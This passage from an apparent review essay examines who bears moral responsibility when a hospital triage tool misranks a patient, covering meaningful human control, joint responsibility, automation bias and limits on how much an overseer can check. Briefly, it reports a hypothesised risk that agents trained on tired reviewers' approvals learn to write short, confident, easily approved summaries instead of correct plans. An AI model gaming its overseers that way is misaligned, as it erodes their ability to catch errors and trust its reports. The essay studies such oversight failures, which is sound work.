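An inquiry could examine many decisions made before the nurse's shift began. The company that built the triage tool chose to rank patients on a recorded complaint and a few vital signs, so how the man looked could not affect his place in the queue. It also chose how to weigh severe pain against a small risk of death. The hospital's managers decided that a ranking would stand unless someone changed it, that one nurse could watch forty patients, and that her screen would show ranks without reasons. Together, these decisions largely settled which mistakes the department would tolerate.

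Some writers conclude that the moral function belongs to the organisation as a whole. That function is to judge, justify and answer for decisions, and no one in the triage case was equipped to do all three. The nurse could have judged how ill the man was, but she had no say in how the tool weighed pain against risk. The engineers could explain the ranking, but they never saw him. The managers could change the staffing or stop using the tool, but they knew little about how it worked and nothing about him. A more conscientious nurse would not have solved this problem, because other people held the information and authority she lacked.

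### Control with nobody watching

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out what it would take for people to control a machine from a distance. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an everyday action only if whatever produces it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man may know that he should go out and help someone in the street, yet be unable to because his phobia does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to a machine together with the people who design and use it.

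Their version of the first requirement, which they call tracking, is that a system under meaningful human control must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A good record does not prove that a system does this. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing whether a system tracks the right thing therefore means asking what it would do if the facts were different.

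Tracing is the requirement that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that people may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink.

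Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system while it runs. The system may track the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers. An automated car, for instance, should follow society's traffic rules, whatever its driver thinks of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who say that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They think a person can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand, and that someone who is present but presses a button by reflex when a light comes on lacks the relevant kind of control.

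In the triase case, the staff want the sickest patients to be seen first. Suppose the man had arrived with the same complaint and vital signs but had only indigestion. The tool would have ranked him the same, so his rank did not depend on whether he was seriously ill, and tracking failed. The managers could have fixed this without an overseer, either by ordering a heart trace for every older patient with upper stomach pain and having the tool use the result, or by sending all such patients straight to a doctor so that the tool never had to rank them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend the same approach for cars that cannot cope with pedestrians and cyclists, suggesting that these cars could have their own lanes.

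The hospital would meet the tracing condition if the manager who approved the tool had studied its test results, knew that it tended to underrate stomach pain, and accepted that patients' families could hold her responsible for using it. She could do all this months before the man came in, and she would not need to be at work when he did.

An organisation can also fail the tracing condition when many capable people are involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one person understands both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap. Something similar could happen if the tool's engineers knew that it missed unusual heart attacks but assumed that nurses would catch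 them, while the manager who expected to answer for the tool believed that it rarely made mistakes.

The wording of the tracing condition leaves unclear whether someone must actually understand the tool or only be able to. A manager who never opened the vendor's test report was still "in the position to understand" the tool, which seems a good reason to blame her. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and for that purpose someone has to have read the report.

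They also acknowledge that people may use a system for bad ends even when it is under meaningful human control. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, since the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly to blame. A hospital that set its tool to favour rich patients would satisfy them too.

### Responsible together

Tracing guarantees the man's widow at least one person to turn to, but several people shaped the ranking. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) explains how all of them could be responsible for it. He holds that only human beings bear moral responsibility, so he understands collective responsibility as responsibility that individuals hold jointly. People act jointly when each does their part believing that together they will achieve a shared end, which each has only because the others do.

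Miller's example is a drone strike. A soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study video from a drone and confirm it, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is individually responsible for his own contribution and jointly responsible with the others for the man's death. The analysts share responsibility for the death even though they only looked at video, because they did so to settle whether the operator should fire.

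Institutions can add to these responsibilities. Like Hardimon, Miller thinks that a role can give its holder new moral duties, and he infers that an organisation can close a responsibility gap by redesigning its jobs. Like the sceptics about such gaps, he holds commanders responsible for unjust harm if they used a weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable.

Miller thinks a machine could not take over one of these jobs in the full sense, because it cannot act for moral reasons. At best it can follow a stand-in for a moral rule, such as holding fire when there are unarmed two-legged figures near the target. He prefers weapons that need a person to approve every attack, provided they can do the job, and he would ban weapons that nobody can override. But in theatres of war he would allow some weapons with a human on the loop, depending on what is at stake. He describes three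 situations.

- The staff have enough time and information to judge each target and can stop each attack. 
- There are too many attackers to judge one by one, but someone can decide whether the automatic defence should start and can halt it at any point. A warship might face a squadron of manned aircraft at sea, with no civilians nearby.
- A single attacker is approaching, and although an override exists, nobody has time to make an informed decision about using it. A suicide pilot might be about to drop an enormously destructive bomb on a city.

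Miller allows the weapon in the last two situations because people could not mount the defence themselves and the consequences of having none might be terrible. He regards both as moral dilemmas, since the warship might shoot down an ally's aircraft and the weapon defending the city might kill civilians close to the target, perhaps after a mistaken identification. He is more permissive than Amoroso and Tamburrini, who came to accept a mere veto only for defences against objects. He holds that the commanders who choose to deploy such a weapon are jointly responsible for what it does and should plan for these situations.

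The less time an overseer has, the earlier somebody has to make the moral judgment. An overseer who can examine each target makes a moral judgment about each one. On the warship she judges the engagement as a whole, and she is responsible if she fails to stop the defence when she should. When the bomber approaches, she doesn't have enough time to use her switch well, so the commanders have to make the moral judgment when they plan the defence.

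Miller writes only about war, but the triage nurse is in a similar position to the overseer on the warship. She cannot examine forty rankings, but she might notice that several patients near the bottom look very ill, and switch the tool off. The hospital could make this her duty and give her the authority to do it. Miller adds that shutting down a weapon should leave the force no worse off than if nobody had activated it. For the hospital, this means keeping enough nurses who can still rank patients by hand.

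Miller's account fits a drone crew better than a supply chain. An engineer who wrote the tool's code two years ago, for dozens of hospitals, hardly shares an end with this nurse in the way an analyst shares one with the operator next door. Miller says that designers and manufacturers who knew of a danger also share the joint responsibility. That seems right, but surely because they knew and did nothing, which is ordinary fault and does not require a joint action.

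### Giving machines a share

Miller shares responsibility only among people. Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, would give machines a share as well. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that responsibility is a role society assigns to encourage good behaviour. On this view, a machine's responsibility depends on whether it has a part to play in the system and whether holding it to standards makes the system behave better, not on whether it has free will or a mind. Designers and users are responsible for building, supervising and updating the machine, and the machine is responsible for carrying out its tasks ethically.

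They think this is necessary because machines that learn may act in ways their designers did not predict, and too fast for people to supervise. They give as an example a proposal by Gianfranco Basti, one of the three, and Giuseppe Vitiello. Engineers first put ethical constraints into the machine's training. A program that trades shares, for instance, would learn to maximise profit subject to conditions on where the money comes from and goes. A separate program, using explicit logical rules that people can inspect, then checks each decision against a code of ethics before it takes effect. In the emergency department, such a checker could reject any ranking that left an older man with upper stomach pain near the bottom.

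Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues do not test the proposal, but a checker of this kind might well have saved the man. Like a fuse, it could do so without being responsible for anything. They say that guilt and punishment are irrelevant to machines and that we should concentrate on learning from failures. This is reasonable advice for engineers, but it offers little to the widow, who may want the hospital to admit that it wronged her husband as well as to improve its software. They insist that ultimate responsibility lies with the people who create, deploy and regulate such systems. In the triage case that includes both the company and the hospital, but they do not say how to divide responsibility between the two.

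Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues disagree with Miller partly over the meaning of "responsible". They mean roughly that a machine can have an assigned task and that engineers can correct it when it performs the task badly. Miller is concerned with who can recognise a duty to a patient and deserve blame for neglecting it.

### Justifying the system before using it

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green wants to make particular people answerable before an algorithm goes into use. Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Ten of the 41 concern two controversial subjects, a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania and the risk scores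 that American criminal courts use, so the counts do not represent laws worldwide.

He finds that all three approaches expect people to do things that, according to most of the research, they do badly. An agency can avoid a ban on purely automated decisions by adding a person who signs everything. Discretion often makes decisions worse. American judges regularly overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Explanations, which are meant to make oversight more meaningful, can lead people to trust an algorithm even when it is wrong.

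Green also cites a study which found that staff using the Pennsylvania tool overrode many of its errors, which is some evidence that oversight can work. Much of the research he relies on was done in laboratories, and all of it predates today's AI systems. This research gives good reason not to assume that oversight works, but it cannot show that oversight fails everywhere.

Green's second complaint is that a promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system and then blame the staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators could have done better, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for the system's use. Green adds that even perfect oversight would not help if a system's purpose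 were unjust, because correcting every false match would only make unjust surveillance more effective.

He therefore proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision calls for and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
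| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, mostly or entirely, with an algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, mostly or entirely, with an algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can do so. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the algorithm, followed by monitoring once it is in service. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

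Triage calls for some discretion, because someone has to weigh pain against danger. Under Green's scheme, people would therefore still do most of the ranking, even if the tool were trustworthy, unless research showed that the tool helped them. The hospital would have had to test the tool with nurses watching as many patients as on a real shift. Such a trial might well have shown the managers, before a patient died, that nobody can check forty rankings.

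Crootof and colleagues similarly advise lawmakers to avoid the MABA-MABA trap by regulating the whole human-machine system rather than simply adding a person to a machine. Lawmakers already do this with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Regulating the whole system means attending to the design of the technology, the behaviour of its users and the organisation they work in.

### Many hands

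The usual objection to sharing responsibility so widely is that nobody ends up with any. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Each may have done very little, and may have been less careful because someone else was supposed to check. In the triage case, the engineers could blame the managers, the managers could blame the nurse, and the nurse could blame the tool.

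Miller replies that joint responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. If four people together push a car off a cliff, none of them is responsible for only a quarter of the fall. People seem to assign blame in a similar way, since participants in the triage experiments blamed the hospital's board more for a poor design without blaming the nurse less. Miller would still let punishment vary with each person's contribution, and would generally punish commanders more than their subordinates. He would also count as responsible those who failed to stop or report what the others were doing. If many small contributions added up to a serious wrong but none was a crime by itself, he thinks there could be grounds for holding the institution criminally liable.

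This does not help an investigator who cannot find out who did what. Green's written justification would help, because it records who decided to use the tool and on what evidence. It also gives those people a reason to be careful when they decide, whereas an inquiry happens only after the death.

Blame is harder to assign when everybody takes reasonable care and the system still fails. Suppose the company tested its tool in departments where each nurse watched ten patients, the managers set staffing at a level that had always been safe before, and the nurse worked as fast as anyone could. Each decision would have been harmless alone, but together they led to a patient's death. The company, the managers and the nurse can't be jointly blamed, because none of them was at fault. But the hospital can make it somebody's job to test the tool, the staffing and the screen together before patients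 depend on them. If nobody has that job, whoever should have assigned it is at fault. There may be nobody to blame if a patient dies even though the testing was done well.

### What moves and what stays

All of these replies still depend on individuals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person who understands both the system and her own responsibility for it. Miller assigns joint responsibility to people, and Green wants the leaders of agencies to account for their choices. Their proposals move most of the moral function from the person at the screen to the people who design, approve and staff the system.

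Those people would still have their duties if the machine made better decisions than any nurse. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a better decision, whether the tool is good enough to use on patients, and what the hospital owes to those it fails. Managers are also better placed than the nurse to make these decisions, because they have weeks to think instead of seconds. But a manager can sign a report she has not read, just as a clerk can approve a decision he has not examined. Moving the moral function up the organisation helps only if the people who take it on have the knowledge and time to carry it out.

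The nurse keeps some of the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system. Before he flies, he has to check, or have others check, that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers have to make that check possible. If he neglects the check and later cannot prevent a crash, he may be responsible. If he did his part and the fault lay in the design, the responsibility passes to the designers. The nurse could likewise ask before her shift whether she will be able to see why the tool ranks patients as it does, and whether she can switch it off. If the answer to either question is no, she should say so. Green would also hold operators accountable, but less so when the organisation should never have used the algorithm or could not reasonably expect them to oversee it.

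Some of the work also cannot be done in advance. A manager can explain to the widow why the hospital ranks patients as it does and why the tool seemed safe. But the manager made those decisions before the man fell ill, and could not have noticed that he was grey and sweating. Someone in the emergency department has to look at him, though it need not be the person watching the screen.

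## Whether an overseer can know and control enough to be responsible

The nurse who looks at the man with stomach pain can be responsible for what happens to him only if she can find out that he is in danger and do something about it. The triage case has so far left open whether she could do either. Researchers have recently tried to specify what an overseer needs, and have tested people in similar roles. Many of the people they studied are programmers who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little help.

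### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that an overseer's main job is to reduce risk. They hold that she does this effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

- Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, for instance by stopping it or overriding its output.
- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about her situation to tell when something is going wrong and which action would help.
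- Self-control means that she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which nothing ever happens may lack it, because no normal person could keep her mind on the job.
- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests. An overseer who overrules a university admissions tool whenever it ranks people of colour highly has power and knowledge, but he makes the risk worse.

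Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. A nurse who could have saved the man but couldn't be bothered meets those three conditions but lacks fitting intentions, so she is both ineffective and blameworthy. A nurse who cares a great deal but sees only forty ranks on a screen is also ineffective, but she isn't to blame. If this is right, a hospital that equips a nurse to catch errors has also done most of what it must do before it can fairly hold her responsible.

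The definition needs amending because it covers only the overseer's condition at the time of the decision. Taken literally, it would excuse Rafaela Vasquez, who did not know that Elaine Herzberg was in the road because Vasquez was looking down. As with the drunk driver whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, the conditions have to cover what the overseer could have known and done from the start of her shift. This would distinguish a nurse who is exhausted after a night out from one whose manager has given her a third double shift.

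Sterz and colleagues also count some very fast reactions as self-controlled, such as when an overseer sees that a factory robot is milliseconds from injuring a worker and hits the stop button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven denied that someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has the relevant kind of control. The two judgments are compatible if what matters is whether the person has seen the danger for herself, since only the factory overseer knows why she is pressing the button.

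How much power or knowledge is enough depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify it. They list 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer, and some can do either. A duty to explain her decisions may make her more attentive. But if she has to file a report each time she overrides the system, she may not override it when she doubts that her explanation will satisfy anyone. Time pressure can reduce her knowledge and, in extreme cases, her power, as when she has only a split second to use an override.

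### What the set-up lets a person change

An overseer's power depends largely on where in the process she contributes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the possibilities with an idea from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. The idea is a machine that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. The paper puts a person in the oracle's place. It calls a question real if different answers could lead the machine to different outputs, and it leaves aside the person's ability to stop the machine altogether. This gives three main set-ups, which the paper illustrates with a program that plans car journeys.

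| Set-up | Real questions | What the person can change | The route planner | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial monitoring | None | Only whether the process finishes | It shows one route, which the driver takes or ignores | The person trusts the machine too much, tires, or lacks the courage to stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, as the last step | The final output | It offers the fastest route, the most economical one and others, and the driver picks | An unclear screen, late notice or too little time spoils the only human judgment, and nobody checks it |
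| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | The course of the calculation | It asks who is travelling, when and why, and may suggest the train | Roles blur, fatigue and biases build up, and many small exchanges hide the fact that the person has changed little |

In mathematical terms, endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns its problem into a single question for the person and outputs the answer unchanged. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the machine can query the person repeatedly and compute between queries. The same person can help solve more problems through involved interaction than through endpoint action.

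People differ from oracles, though, as Chiodo and colleagues show. A machine that asks a person 20 yes-or-no questions in a row could in principle ask one question at the end instead, with an option for every combination of answers. The two procedures are mathematically equivalent, but in the second the person would have to choose from 2²⁰ options, which is more than a million.

The triage nurse has endpoint action under this scheme because she can change the order the tool produces. She is on the loop in Baum and Laux's terms because the queue moves without her. The first description concerns what she could change if she acted, and the second concerns whether anything waits for her to act. Her responsibility depends on both. She can move the man up the queue, but nothing in the process prompts her to.

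The Notre-Dame fire of April 2019 shows how endpoint action can fail even when the machine works. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the cathedral's alarm system detected the fire and sent the message "fire", without an exact location, to an employee who was working alone on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the building next door. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade, and the manager did not pick up. More than thirty minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. The employee had to make the last decision without training for it and with almost no information from the alarm system.

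Too many alarms can do similar damage. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground past AI scanners and a second check by hand. Early accounts attributed the failure to human error in the second check. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the staff may have been searching a steady flow of people flagged by the scanners, hardly any of them armed, and may have grown tired or stopped trusting the scanners.

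They recommend that designers aim for involved interaction where they can, since it gives a person the most chances to notice problems and bring in her values. But they think it has an unavoidable drawback. After a long exchange between person and machine, nobody may be able to work out which contribution led to the harm, even with a full log. This makes an inquiry harder, but it does not show that the person was any less responsible. If two doctors talk a case over for an hour and agree on the wrong treatment, we can hold both responsible without knowing who first suggested it.

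### A drone with one way out

A designer can also take choices away from an overseer for safety. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects the overseer's sense of responsibility. They had 274 volunteers watch ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone in flight. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as dangerous weather. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

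One group could choose from all six actions, and the others from the four, two or one that an AI system left open. The software greyed out the rest as unsafe. The researchers simulated the AI and made it perfectly accurate for the first nine flights, so the correct action was always available. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, including some that looked sensible. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

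People with only one available action felt less responsible than any other group. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Reducing the number of actions from six to four or two made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. The group with one action also chose better and faster than the others, but people with two actions did not do significantly better than people with six.

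The improvement measures how good the simulated AI was, because the only available action was the right one on the nine flights that Faas and colleagues scored. An AI acting alone would have done at least as well. It is more surprising that removing four of the six actions did not help. The AI always removed the least suitable actions first, and participants may not have been tempted by those anyway.

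The paper contains two inconsistencies. Its abstract states that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of actions, but the results section reports a statistically significant effect (H = 11.35, p < .01), with a difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly. The paper is also inconsistent about how often participants rejected every action. The figures for the four groups (22, 11, 6 and 11) add up to 50, but the discussion gives a total of 44. Neither inconsistency affects the main finding, but the first makes it unsafe to conclude that the AI's share of responsibility stayed the same when the overseers' share fell.

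A bigger limit is that people can feel responsible without being responsible. Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, so under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, nobody in any group was responsible for it. People who had two, four or six actions to choose from still felt more responsible than people who had one. They may have been responding to the appearance of a choice. They may also have been thinking of earlier crashes, since they could pick wrong actions on the first nine flights and the group with one action could not.

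The word "responsible" is ambiguous here too. Faas and colleagues infer from the ratings that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, which most philosophers would call a mistake. They worry that an overseer who thinks this way may assume the AI has already weighed the moral considerations. But someone who agrees that "the system was responsible for the crash" may mean only that the system caused it, which Hart called causal responsibility.

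### Choices that change nothing

Faas and colleagues conclude from the experiment that restricting an overseer's actions can make a system safer, but can also remove the moral responsibility the organisation wanted the overseer to bear. In their data, safety improved only in the group that had no meaningful choice left. They ask whether the law should require human oversight in such a case, since the person adds nothing to safety and cannot fairly be held responsible for the result.

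Faas and colleagues also see that if people feel responsible whenever they have two buttons, a designer might be tempted to escape the dilemma by adding a second button that does no good. The overseer would then have a pseudo-choice, because no option could improve the outcome. Sterz and colleagues write of "pseudo-options", and mention stop buttons that don't work and organisations that ignore whatever the overseer does. Rejecting all the actions could not have saved the drone, and Faas and colleagues think this is why participants seldom did so. Both groups hold that oversight made up of pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible. An organisation that relied on it would make the overseer a moral crumple zone, and she would blame herself as well.

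Chiodo and colleagues' test for a real question would not always expose a pseudo-choice. On the tenth flight, for example, different actions might have sent the drone into different trees, which would count as different outputs. To decide whether an overseer is responsible for a bad outcome, we have to ask whether any option would have led to a better one and whether she had a way of knowing which it was.

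A pseudo-choice also differs from a real but unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line. The triage nurse could switch off the tool and rank everyone by hand. This would slow the department down, and her manager might be furious, but a person would again decide the order of patients. She therefore keeps some responsibility as long as she has that option. If she would lose her job for using it, she still has the power to switch off the tool, but her manager has made it unreasonable to expect her to do so.

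The dilemma is less general than the drone experiment suggests. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used automatically. If it has several, a person picks from them, and for certain tasks the choices are more accurate than when the person considers every possible answer. So restricting a person's options can improve accuracy and still leave them a real choice. In a hospital, the tool might narrow the most urgent case to three patients, whom a nurse would then examine. She would be responsible for her choice among the three, and the people who set the rule for when cases go to her would be responsible for the cases she never saw.

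If one action really is always best, the organisation can let the machine take it and stop saying that the person decides. A hospital whose screen offers only a "confirm" button should not tell the man's widow that a nurse approved his place in the queue.

### Missing the machine's mistakes

An overseer with real options may still not notice when she needs to use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Green's survey of oversight policies relied on years of research into this bias, but newer studies suggest that its strength varies considerably.

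*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants identified something, then received AI advice and could change their answer. Automation bias here meant giving up one's own answer for wrong advice, and its rate was 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. If a hospital taught its nurses only to distrust the tool, they might therefore overturn more correct rankings without catching many more wrong ones.

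Effort also affects whether people correct a machine. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. An interface that lets the nurse agree with one click but makes her fill in a form to disagree is likely to discourage corrections in the same way. The evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, concludes from earlier research that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

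Who takes part in a study may matter even more. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks from their own field found much weaker evidence or none. These results are more reassuring about an experienced nurse than about temporary staff who review claims for an agency but have never decided one.

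Expertise helps only if an error leaves some trace that an expert could find. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats effective oversight as depending on how detectable the errors are, on the person's ability to identify them, and on what she can do about them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when errors are hard to detect. They gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them.

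Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, several said they had noticed their own carelessness only when something visibly went wrong. It was unclear whether they stayed careful afterward. An overseer's activity and confidence are therefore unreliable signs of good oversight, because someone can read and run tests for an hour without doing anything that would expose the error.

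People may also grow used to approving over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. The approval rate for code that human programmers submitted to the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

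Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would have kept inspecting as closely as before. That inference is weak, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, and several of the agents were updated during the period. The researchers had no measure of code quality and say they cannot rule this explanation out. Their figures do show that an organisation that looks only at approval rates cannot tell a reviewer who has learned that the machine is reliable from one who has stopped checking.

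### Seventy-two seconds

All these difficulties grow with the number of decisions. An overseer who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, or 63 if she takes an hour's break. In that time she has to read the case, find any information the machine left out, decide, and record the result.

If a proper look takes five minutes, she can examine 96 cases in eight hours, and the other 304 go through unexamined. If the machine gets 2 percent of its decisions wrong, 8 of the 400 are errors. With no way to tell which cases to pick, she would find about two of them. She could instead spend five minutes on each of the 40 most worrying cases and skim the rest, but that would leave about 47 seconds for each of the others. It would also help only if the errors looked worrying, and the man with stomach pain did not look worrying on the screen.

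A more accurate machine does not solve this. If only one decision in a thousand is wrong, she will encounter an error about once every two and a half shifts, and she has to stay ready for it through nearly a thousand cases in which agreeing is correct.

Some people who supervise AI agents already respond to such numbers by no longer reviewing each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble that agents caused with users' files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users switch to this setting, which they call "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request gave the user too little information. For example, it might show only a short, ordinary-looking command that starts a script. Approving the command would authorise everything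 in the script, which the user could not see from the request even with more time.

Many organisations still rely on people to check what agents do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use, of which 74 percent depended mainly on human evaluation. In 68 percent, the agent took at most ten steps before someone intervened, a pace a person might manage. But suppose a company ran 30,000 agents at once. If each agent asked for one approval an hour, and each approval took 72 seconds, 600 people would have to be reviewing at every moment. Much of the agents' work might be harmless, but nobody could watch all of it, so somebody would have to decide in advance which actions a person sees.

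The amount of review a system needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate triage tools should ask how much of the nurse's attention each will need.

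### What the work does to the overseer

Even an overseer who starts out well may become worse at the job by doing it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They ran no experiment and base the claim on other people's research. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when finally required to step in.

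Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents make oversight even harder, because the overseer has to follow a long plan she did not write while the agent produces more text than she can read. They add that the approvals she gives when tired may do lasting damage. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train the next version, that version may learn to write what is easy to approve, such as short, confident summaries, instead of correct plans.

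The evidence is uneven. Much of it concerns people who use AI to write or solve problems, including early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with it, and some of the rest is programmers' own accounts of boredom. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and no study in their review has measured it. Some critics expect people to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for its user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a plan. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. The loss of practice is more plausible, and Fitts's group warned of it in 1951.

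### A post that can carry responsibility

Several of these problems have practical remedies, which together suggest how a hospital would have to arrange the nurse's work before it could fairly hold her responsible for the queue.

The hospital would first time how long an experienced nurse takes to check a ranking properly, then use that to limit how many patients she is assigned. At five minutes each, with an hour's break, she could check 84 rankings in an eight-hour shift. If more patients came, the hospital would have to bring in another nurse, let her slow the queue, or have the tool pick out the doubtful cases for her to check. In the last case, whoever chose the rule for picking them would be responsible for the patients it left out.

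She would also need evidence that does not come from the tool. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their own view before they see the machine's output, so that it does not influence them. The nurse could look at each patient and note how urgent he seems before she sees his rank. This takes time, and people tend to dislike systems that work this way, but she would have seen a man who was grey and sweating.

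The overseer should find it about as easy to disagree with the tool as to agree with it, and her manager should not judge her by how many patients she gets through. She also should not gain from approving the ranking. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who also has to watch a hiring tool for unfairness. If the only way to correct the tool is to invite applicants who look weaker on paper, the recruiter's two duties conflict.

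To keep her skills, the nurse could spend some shifts ranking patients without the tool and rotate between watching the screen and treating people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers are more likely to want to do their work well if it is motivating and satisfying. The hospital also has to find out whether she is still catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and treating any misses as a sign that the overseer needs a break or more training. A planted error in a live emergency department could delay a real patient's care, so the hospital would have to use old cases in an exercise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is surveillance and that employers may turn the results against staff. If the nurse expects to lose her job for missing a test case, she will learn to look for test cases instead of real errors.

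When only some of these conditions are met, an overseer is responsible for only part of the queue. A nurse who had time to examine 84 of 400 rankings is responsible for those 84, for how she chose them, and for telling her manager she could not examine the rest. If the manager knew this and still left her with all 400, he is responsible for letting the other 316 through unchecked.

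## How to divide moral decisions between people and machines in a team

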